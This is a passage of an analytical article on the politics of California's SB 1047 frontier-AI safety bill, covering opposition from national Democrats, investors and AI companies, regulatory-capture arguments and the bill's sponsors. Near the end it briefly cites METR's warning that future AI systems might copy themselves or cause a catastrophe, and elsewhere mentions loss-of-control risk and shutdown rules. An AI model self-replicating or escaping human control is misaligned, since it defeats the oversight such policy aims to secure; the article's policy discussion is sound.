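Neither lawsuit contradicts the endorsement. A person can want the government to prevent an AI-assisted plague and still think it should not read a company's list of datasets or police a chatbot's opinions. Musk's silence on SB 53 is harder to explain. That law came from the same senator and was narrower than SB 1047 and cheaper to comply with, so belief, rivalry and low cost all gave him some reason to support it. But his political position had changed since 2024. He had spent months inside an administration that opposed state AI laws, and his company would soon have that administration's help in court. He may have kept quiet out of loyalty or convenience, or he may have lost interest in California bills.

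Musk weighed in again on September 12, 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Musk responded, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). OpenAI's Sam Altman also agreed with Amodei, so Musk was siding with his oldest rival in the industry. This supports the view that his worry about AI is real, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because Musk's post didn't commit xAI to anything and a company behind the leaders has less to lose from a slowdown.

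Musk was mostly alone on the right in supporting SB 1047. He showed that a person could support both Trump and a law against catastrophic AI risk, but he did not try to persuade other Republicans to back the bill. xAI and the Trump administration later joined forces to try to overturn a state AI law.

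## Why national Democrats opposed a Democratic bill

On August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047 if it reached him. Members of Congress seldom comment on bills in their state's legislature, and GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the letter an "admittedly unusual move." Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day, writing that "many of us in Congress" considered it "well-intentioned but ill informed," KQED reported. According to The American Prospect, this was apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

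Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organized the letter. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names the other signers as Ro Khanna, Nanette Barragán, Scott Peters, Ami Bera, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas. They came from different parts of the party, so faction did not decide who opposed the bill. Khanna had co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, and both he and Barragán belonged to the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Peters, Bera and Correa belonged to the business-friendly New Democrat Coalition, and Correa was also a Blue Dog, one of the most conservative Democrats in the House.

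The signers and Pelosi were nine of California's 40 House Democrats. The other 31 had no vote on a state bill and could stay out of the debate, so the letter does not show what the whole delegation thought.

### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren had already made most of the group's arguments in an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Her main objection was that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill asked. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet issued. Developers could therefore be sued over tests that nobody had standardized.

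Four days later, Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that NIST had just published detailed draft guidance. The largest developers had also promised to run such tests, first at the White House and then at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice added in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to the signers, that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance.

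Lofgren had a point, since the standards existed only as drafts. But the August 15 amendments weakened her objection by requiring developers to take "reasonable care," which a court can judge even when the science is new.

Lofgren still opposed the bill after the amendments. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, that the bill had improved but that there was still no sound evidence for such a restrictive law. They seem to have doubted the danger as well as the tests for it. Lofgren had told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Wiener cited an MIT biologist who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

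The eight signers also complained that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the bill was about dangers such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and that California handles most problems in separate bills. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from election deepfakes to discrimination, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those too. The list was a good answer to the charge that the legislature was neglecting present harms. His claim that the bill was not about existential risk was less convincing, because a California State Assembly staff analysis had praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction."

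### Open models and universities

Lofgren argued that the bill would make the original developer of an open model liable for what other people did with it, so companies would stop releasing the models that startups and researchers relied on. She cited a July report in which an agency of Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting these models for the time being.

Lofgren also warned that "kill switches" would ruin businesses built on other companies' models, because no entrepreneur would rely on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener answered that the shutdown rule applied only to copies in the developer's own possession. The June amendments had already added that limit, so her objection no longer applied to the bill.

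Her argument about liability held up better. Axios explained that even after the August amendments, the original developer remained responsible for a version that someone else had modified for less than $10 million. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defense, but its lawyers might still have advised it to keep the model private. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and said it wanted AI regulation, told Roll Call it shared this worry. People with no stake in Meta held the objection too, though it also suited Meta, the biggest American company releasing open models.

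The argument about universities also depended on companies releasing fewer models. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked how universities would train the next generation of AI leaders without access to the proper models and data, in an article quoted by CalChamber (2024), the state Chamber of Commerce. No university was spending $100 million to train a model, so the bill would have hurt academics only if it had led companies to release less. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, would have given academics computing power in return. Lofgren supported that part of the bill and its whistleblower protections.

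Lofgren's last practical concern was that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians, as Meta had recently done with some models in Europe. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. He added that the exodus people had predicted over California's data privacy law never happened. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they agreed with him, and one called the idea of companies leaving "complete nonsense." But Wiener did not really address the European example, which suggested that a company might stay in California and still delay a product there.

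### Waiting for Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo knew they could be accused of inconsistency. They reminded Rivas that they had fought in Washington to protect California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution from federal preemption. They argued that AI was different because the technology crossed borders, only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries, and the United States could lose its lead over China.

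Wiener replied that, except for the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data." He also said he would support a strong federal law that replaced California's. The two sides therefore disagreed less about who should eventually regulate frontier models than about what to do in the meantime, and on that question Wiener had the better argument. Lofgren's committee advanced nine AI bills that September, but all faced an uncertain future in the Republican-controlled House. According to KQED, nothing with the scope of SB 1047 had passed any committee in Congress by the time of the veto.

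Pelosi's position was somewhat different because in 2018 she had stood beside Wiener to support his state bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and had praised his "great leadership" (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress at the time, and Trump's regulators had repealed the federal rules, so a state law was the obvious way for a Democrat to oppose the repeal.

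Pelosi told KQED that California had "the responsibility to do the right thing" but that this bill did not do the job. She was objecting to the bill itself and leaving room for a different state law, although with a Democrat back in the White House by August 2024, she could easily have said that AI was Washington's job.

### Constituents and donors

Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they had reason to listen to AI companies even without donations. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, an old ally of Wiener's, also opposed the bill while running for reelection. Local industry is a weaker explanation for the other signers, whose districts were in San Diego (Peters), the Sacramento suburbs (Bera), Orange County (Correa) and the Los Angeles area (Barragán and Cárdenas). And both of San Francisco's Assembly members voted for the bill two weeks later, despite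 the industry's presence there.

The most detailed evidence about donors comes from journalist Garrison Lovely's article in The American Prospect. Lovely looked at the 20 biggest career contributors to each of the three members from Silicon Valley. Leading AI companies and investors had given the three more than $2.7 million, and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together this was nearly half of the money from those top contributors. Google accounted for almost $1 million and employed Lofgren's daughter as a lawyer.

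These figures show close ties to the industry, but they do not show that money changed anyone's position. They include personal gifts from employees, many of whom presumably lived in or near these districts. Khanna refuses money from political action committees, so his share would have come from individuals. The totals also cover whole careers, more than 30 years in Eshoo's case, and Lovely gives no figures for the other five signers. Lovely later reported in a Guardian opinion piece that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been the first to publish the eight members' letter. Somebody evidently passed it to the firm, which was campaigning against the bill, but that does not prove the firm helped write it.

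Lovely also reported that Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson told him that she "does not own any stocks" and had no part in the transactions, which were her husband's. SB 1047 would hardly have affected those investments, because its maximum civil penalties were a fraction of the cost of training a model, a trivial amount to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each. Investors may have feared the precedent more than the bill, but no one has produced evidence that Pelosi was thinking about share prices.

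Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the lawmakers' motives "transparent" and pointed to Google's donations and to a wealthy investor close to Pelosi. The article shows that Google and the investor had access to Democratic leaders. But the donations don't show that money changed anyone's position, because donors also give to members of Congress who already agree with them.

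### Whom they believed

Pelosi cited two authorities in her statement, the congressional letter and an article Li had written for Fortune. It was natural for Pelosi to trust Li, who was one of the most admired AI researchers in California and spoke for universities. According to The Guardian, the Fortune article did not disclose that Li also ran a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. That is a real conflict of interest, although Li's concern about universities' access to models was reasonable. Newsom also trusted Li, and after the veto he made her one of the leaders of an expert group on frontier models, as the California State Senate later noted.

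Lofgren and Eshoo had more technical help. They said they had relied in large part on the Democratic staff of the science committee, mainly scientists, engineers and legal and policy experts. Their letter to Rivas cited a paper arguing that some apparent leaps in AI abilities were a statistical illusion, and testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known skeptic of claims about AI. The professional staff of the Assembly's privacy committee studied the same bill and called its requirements "not onerous."

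The footnotes to Lofgren's two letters and Wiener's reply have no works in common. Lofgren cited researchers who thought the dangers exaggerated or unproven, and Wiener cited security experts and the AI companies' own reports. This is good evidence that beliefs about catastrophic risk divided the two sides. It is harder to tell whether those beliefs came before their positions on the bill, because politicians and their staff can look for experts who support a position they have already taken. But Lofgren's doubts were specific, and she credited Wiener for the parts of the bill she liked. A member who only wanted to please donors would have had little reason to write in such detail.

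### The contest for Pelosi's seat

San Francisco's politicians had a more personal explanation for Pelosi's opposition. She was 84, and many people expected Wiener to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Politico reported the suggestion that Pelosi was opposing SB 1047 to hold back her daughter's potential rival. "They don't know what they're talking about," she told KQED, and said her opposition had nothing to do with elections.

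Later events show that the rivalry was real. Wiener declared his candidacy in October 2025, before Pelosi announced her retirement in November. This annoyed her, according to *Nancy Pelosi stoops to conquer*, Nevius's column on the race. Pelosi's daughter Christine ran for Wiener's state Senate seat instead. Wiener told a reporter that his once-strong relationship with Pelosi had become "a little bit strained" because he had been so open about his plans and would not step aside for her daughter, according to ABC 17 News.

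None of this shows what Pelosi was thinking in August 2024. Much of the bad feeling came from what Wiener did a year later, and a politician can dislike a rival and sincerely dislike his bill too. The theory also doesn't explain why the eight members who had no family stake in the race opposed the bill before she did. At most, the contest might explain why Pelosi broke her long habit of staying out of state bills instead of leaving the matter to Lofgren.

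### Why Washington and Sacramento differed

About four in five Democrats in the state legislature voted for SB 1047 in the end. They included progressives and moderates, and they answered to many of the same voters as the Democrats in Congress who opposed it. The disagreement probably had more to do with the different jobs of state legislators and members of Congress than with faction or geography.

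Lofgren and Eshoo had spent years on federal AI policy. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the science committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 where AI risks were a major subject. Eshoo and Bera also belonged to the House task force on AI. Peters, Cárdenas and Barragán sat with Eshoo on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. California's rules for frontier models would in practice have become national rules, and these members would have lost influence over a subject they considered their own. They may also have sincerely believed that they understood it better than state legislators did.

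State legislators had the opposite incentives. Setting a national standard in Sacramento would raise their standing, and they were used to acting when Congress did not. They also had to work with Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee and whose goodwill they might need for their own bills. Lofgren needed nothing from him and wrote her letter without first speaking to him about SB 1047. Wiener complained that the letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

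The Assembly vote is a small test of this idea. Evan Low and Luz Rivas, two of the seven Assembly Democrats who voted no, were running for Congress that fall for the seats Eshoo and Cárdenas were giving up. They may have wanted the approval of those members or their donors, or they may have agreed with them. But ambition for federal office did not always lead Democrats to oppose the bill. Laura Friedman, another Assembly Democrat running for Congress, voted for it, and Wiener himself hoped to go to Washington.

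Ted Lieu's case suggests that holding office in Washington did not determine a Democrat's position either. Lieu, a Los Angeles Democrat who co-chaired the House AI task force, did not sign the letter, while Breed opposed the bill as mayor of San Francisco. Democrats in Congress had reasons to prefer federal action, but they still had to decide whether a particular state bill was bad enough to oppose publicly.

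State legislators' attachment to their own powers was easier to see the following spring. In May 2025, when House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, more than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders and the state's delegation to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). They could agree more easily on defending the state's right to regulate AI than on how to regulate it.

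### After the veto

Pelosi thanked Newsom for the veto and said that "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech" should dominate AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Lofgren commended the decision and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked Pelosi and the signers to lead on a federal law, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Congress did not pass such a law that year, and Eshoo and Cárdenas left the House in January 2025.

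Khanna has since moved toward Wiener's view of the states' role. In 2024 he agreed that AI needed legislation but called SB 1047 ineffective and too hard on small businesses, in a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. He wanted labels on AI products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust enforcement instead. By September 2025 he was saying that the problem with AI was "we have no regulation" and that the country needed "basic safety regulations," according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). That December he opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, arguing that meaningful federal legislation was unlikely and that blocking the states would therefore close the only active route to regulation, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). Wiener had made almost the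 same argument to Lofgren in August 2024, days before Khanna signed the letter asking for a veto.

Khanna's position changed more on who should regulate AI than on what AI might do. In April 2026, he called himself neither an "AI accelerationist" nor an "AI doomer" but an "AI democratist," and was promoting a tax on billionaires, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026). His main concerns were still jobs and the concentration of wealth. He had become a fiercer critic of the industry but had not adopted the view of catastrophic risk behind SB 1047.

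Wiener kept saying he wanted a federal law as long as it was strong. In February 2026 he proposed SB 53, the narrower safety law Newsom had signed the previous fall, as a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

In November 2026, Wiener won Pelosi's seat, defeating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the election, with Wiener ahead 55.5 percent to 44.5 in the partial count (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

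The sides in that race did not match the sides on SB 1047 either. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported that Pelosi, much of organized labor and the left-wing Working Families Party backed Chan, while the state and city Democratic parties and several large unions backed Wiener. Both candidates were Democrats with long records on housing and other local matters, and super PACs spent money for Wiener, so the result is poor evidence of what San Franciscans thought about frontier models. It does show that a Democrat could write SB 1047, fight Pelosi, the city's most powerful politician, over it and still win her seat. In January 2027 Wiener will join Congress, the body Lofgren had wanted California to defer to.

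## Investors and AI companies on both sides of the party line

In July 2024, six weeks before the final votes on SB 1047, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced that they would support Donald Trump for president. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was already campaigning against the bill, and so were investors who gave heavily to Democrats. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) lists among the bill's wealthy opponents Ron Conway, long active in San Francisco politics, and Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who was helping fund Kamala Harris's campaign, praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto.

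Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. In 2021 he gave $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom, according to Astral Codex Ten, which also counts Hoffman among the bill's influential opponents. The evidence of Hoffman's opposition is weaker, since his best-known comment came after the bill had failed. Horowitz, who had backed Trump, told his staff in October that he would also donate to groups supporting Harris, an old friend.

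These investors disagreed about who should be president, but they made their money in similar ways. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it had investments in nearly 100 AI developers and was a leading investor in startups and open-source developers. Wealthy Democrats in technology also tend to disagree with their party about regulation. A survey by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, published in 2019, found that technology entrepreneurs mostly agreed with Democrats on taxes and social issues but were much more skeptical of regulation. Conway's opposition to the bill therefore crossed party lines but was typical of his industry.

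The trade groups were just as mixed. In August, eight organizations that described themselves as coming from "across the ideological spectrum" asked Newsom for a veto in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies. The signers included the Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as center-left, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and two associations of Bay Area employers. Google helped fund both NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, which makes that breadth less impressive. The US Chamber of Commerce, long closer to Republicans, sent its own letter, and NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, asked for a veto in September.

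Business groups cited Democrats to make their case against the bill. NetChoice and its cosigners quoted the eight House members, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a computer industry group, quoted Pelosi. They were writing to a Democratic governor about a Democrat's bill, so Pelosi's opinion was more useful to them than any Republican's.

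### Liability

Andreessen Horowitz made the opponents' fullest case in a 14-page letter it sent Wiener on August 2. Several of the letter's complaints were fair at the time, but the last big amendments, 13 days later, made them out of date before legislators voted.

Most opponents objected first to liability. NetChoice and its cosigners wrote that the bill's basic flaw was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* includes an example from Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker writes all his own malicious code but asks a chatbot to polish an email that tricks a wastewater plant's staff into revealing their passwords. Ball wrote that investigating the chatbot's developer would be like prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

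The final bill would probably not have covered Ball's hacker. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a cyberattack counted only if a model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, so polishing an email would not have qualified. Anthropic's July letter addressed the general objection, which is harder to answer. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try. The strength of this argument depends on how well such training works, and it works less well for open models because other people can remove their safeguards.

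Y Combinator made a more alarming claim in a letter it circulated, which said that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." More than 130 founders signed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The claim was based on a clause that required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz replied that officers would be swearing to guesses about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates useless. This was a reasonable objection to the paperwork, but it gave developers little reason to fear prison. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

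Wiener's letter was misleading in places too. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic pointed out three weeks later that the bill, as then written, allowed large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Even the final version let the attorney general ask a court for an order before harm occurred. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and it directed courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid paying.

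Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill created new liability, but the final standard was not especially harsh. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that did roughly what its competitors did would have had a decent defense.

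### Startups

Wiener repeatedly said that the bill did not apply to startups. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless," because several startups it had funded had each raised more than that to train models. It added that the computing power used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill would soon cover many more companies. It compared the threshold to 1990s export controls, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone.

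The bill had no exemption for young or small companies, so a startup with enough money could have been covered. But it counted what a company spent on computing to train a single model, not what it had raised from investors. The comparison with supercomputers also leaves out the definition's most important feature, the dollar threshold. Those export controls measured only computing power, while SB 1047 required a model to exceed thresholds for both computing and cost. As chips improve, the same amount of computing costs less, so a model that would once have cost $100 million to train drops out of the definition.

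The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning. In early August, the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power, however little the fine-tuning cost. The final version fixed this by adding a minimum cost of $10 million.

NetChoice and its cosigners made the more technical objection that the bill measured training costs at the "average market prices" of cloud computing, which nobody really knows because big customers negotiate their own prices. The bill dealt with this by letting each developer make its own reasonable estimate. A company close to the $100 million threshold might have had to consult a lawyer, but not one spending $5 million.

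### Open models

Few startups would have had duties under the bill, so the argument about small companies depended mostly on how it would affect the large companies that give models away. Meta, whose Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times, had the most to lose. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, complained to Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, warned that startups would come to depend on proprietary systems.

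Andreessen Horowitz shared Lofgren's complaint about a "kill switch." The firm interpreted the July text as still covering copies of a model that its developer no longer controlled, but the final wording excluded those copies.

Other burdens on open models remained. A developer had to describe how its tests dealt with changes that others might later make to the model. It also had to file a statement of compliance every year for as long as the model was available to the public. A company can end that duty by withdrawing a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the yearly filings might never have ended.

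The bill's final definition of a "covered model derivative" was also poorly drafted, and the flaw was important. Read literally, it includes lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications in dispute. Axios took the bill to mean that the original developer was responsible for those modifications, and a court would probably have agreed, but opponents had reason to call the text vague. The argument about open models survived the amendments better than any other argument against the bill.

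### Other states and China

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would leave California. Wiener replied, as he later did to Lofgren, that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz correctly responded that the bill did not say this. It defined developers by what they trained and did not mention where they were located or where they sold anything.

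The firm then argued both that the bill was unconstitutional because it regulated companies with no connection to California and that companies could escape it by leaving the state. These claims are hard to reconcile. Leaving would have helped only if courts had rejected the bill's full reach and limited the law to developers inside the state, and they might instead have adopted Wiener's reading.

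Opponents argued that the bill would slow down American developers but not Chinese ones. Formally, the bill would have imposed the same duties on a Chinese company that trained a large enough model, but California's attorney general would have had trouble enforcing them in China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

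The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open model, which was Chinese, about three months behind the best closed ones, and the best American open model about six months behind. SB 1047 might have made the American position worse, but the United States lost the lead without it, so the bill cannot have been as decisive as Stoica's forecast implied.

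### OpenAI and Anthropic write on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill on August 21, 2024. They came to different conclusions even though they were close competitors in the same city, sold access to closed models, and had already adopted safety policies much like the protocols the bill required.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, which had the expertise. He warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and he cited both Lofgren and Pelosi. He never said that OpenAI would find the required tests difficult or expensive, and he was open to state laws on deepfakes, biased hiring and data centers. The bill partly addressed his main objection, since it did not apply where federal law preempted it and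 it required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. But OpenAI wanted California not to regulate frontier models, and the bill could not meet that demand.

In July, Anthropic was more critical of the bill than its later reputation as a supporter suggests. It wrote that it did not support the bill and would do so only if the legislature made all the changes it requested. It wanted to drop the proposed regulator and let each company decide the contents of its own safety protocol. Under its plan, the state would punish companies for lying about their protocols, and a company with a poor protocol would share the blame for a catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted to remove the requirement that cloud providers identify large customers, narrow whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

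Anthropic got roughly half of what it asked for. The amendments removed the regulator and most penalties before harm, but kept the rules on cloud customers and whistleblowers and the 72-hour deadline. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this." Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, set out the pros and cons but did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had realized too late how much unnecessary burdens would hurt their cause.

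Amodei agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought AI could enable serious misuse in biology and cyberattacks within one to three years. Anthropic and OpenAI both took the danger seriously, so their stated disagreement was about whether Congress would act soon enough. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it did not put in a letter. But the bill would have imposed such similar direct costs on the two companies that cost alone does not explain their disagreement.

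Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," according to The Markup. ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta, so either both companies gave similar warnings or one outlet misattributed it.

### The employees' letter

On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Many were contradicting their own employers, and those who held stock had a financial reason to keep quiet. The signers were a tiny, self-selected share of the companies' current and former staff, so the letter shows that some disagreed with their companies' official positions but not how common that disagreement was.

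Employees also had a personal stake in the bill, because it protected people who told the state about dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly. The large companies wrote long letters against the bill but said very little about its whistleblower rules. Those rules were popular and easy to comply with, and attacking them would have looked bad just after the press revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

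### Was the bill regulatory capture?

Many opponents said the bill served the biggest AI companies. One group on the Chamber of Progress's list called it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps." Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument more carefully, writing that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. Goldman noted that the suspicion went back to May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate AI.

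Astral Codex Ten took the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta as proof that the bill was not their plot. Their opposition is good evidence that they did not design it, but a company can oppose a rule that would still help it against its competitors. It may care more about its own costs than its rivals' costs, fear that one modest law will lead to stricter ones, or hope for a weaker federal law. So the companies' opposition does not show who would have gained if the bill had become law.

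Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies than on large ones. If complying with SB 1047 had cost $5 million per model, it would have added 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model. The leading companies would have had a small advantage over a challenger that had just crossed the bill's thresholds. Companies below the thresholds, including nearly every startup that signed Y Combinator's letter, would have paid nothing.

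The bill could also have helped companies with closed models by discouraging open ones. If this argument is right, a developer's position on the bill should depend on whether its models were open or closed.

| Developer | Its best models in 2024 | What fewer open models would have meant for it | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Less free competition | Against |
| Google | Closed | Less free competition | Against |
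| Anthropic | Closed | Less free competition | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support |
| xAI | Closed, after it had released an older one | Less free competition | Musk in favor |
| Meta | Open | A threat to its strategy | Against |

Meta's opposition fits the prediction. OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the bill if they expected it to weaken Meta, but they opposed it. Either they doubted that it would have this effect, or they disliked state regulation more than they disliked competition from free models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI that spring, so Musk was supporting a bill that one of his investors was trying to defeat.

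Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for regulatory capture. It had a closed model and a safety policy close to what the bill required, and legislators amended the bill partly at its request. But most of the changes it asked for reduced the bill's burden on every developer, and one of them, the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, mainly helped smaller companies. A firm trying to burden its competitors would be unlikely to have asked for that. If capture means that an industry gets the rules it wants from the government, the 2024 veto is a better example than the bill, because most of the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated did not want such a law in California.

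### Where they stand in late 2026

Andreessen Horowitz and Conway, who both opposed SB 1047, later backed Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Hoffman had also opposed the bill, but when David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, Hoffman publicly defended the company.

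The heads of the leading AI companies have changed more. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. Two years earlier, their companies had opposed SB 1047, which would not have slowed anyone who took reasonable precautions. Altman can say he has been consistent, since OpenAI's 2024 letter objected mainly to a state making the rules. Still, endorsing a slowdown in principle is easier than accepting a particular law with audits and penalties. Employees had moved faster than their bosses. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. That was about ten times as many as had signed the letter supporting SB 1047.

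Amodei became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but his plan went well beyond SB 1047, which Anthropic had found hard to support because the bill let the state intervene before any harm occurred.

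Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture." The charge is more plausible than it was in 2024, because this time the head of a leading company wrote the proposal himself, and a government that can block training can also keep out newcomers. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most. It would last 90 days, about as long as the best closed models' lead over the best Chinese open model that December. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to suggest giving up that lead.

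## How safety advocates, labor and Hollywood came to the same side

At its first hearing, SB 1047 had few supporters whom a Democratic governor would worry about disappointing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for April 2, 2024, lists 41 organizations in favor, including the three sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, small AI companies and university clubs such as MIT AI Alignment. Only one, a council of Iron Workers' locals, was a union. By the end of September, Governor Newsom had also heard from Hollywood's main actors' union, the country's largest feminist organization, a parents' group and more than 120 people in film and television.

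### What each sponsor wanted

Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, according to a New York Times account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, credits the bill's three sponsors with many of its details and much of its support. He drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mainly wanted developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. It quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had written that it was "no longer obvious" that the next systems could not copy themselves or cause a catastrophe, so someone needed to check whether they could.

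Encode Justice, a group founded by teenagers, made much the same case and stressed that the bill would not burden startups or universities. Sunny Gandhi, who ran its political work, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected opponents to fight back on such a scale.
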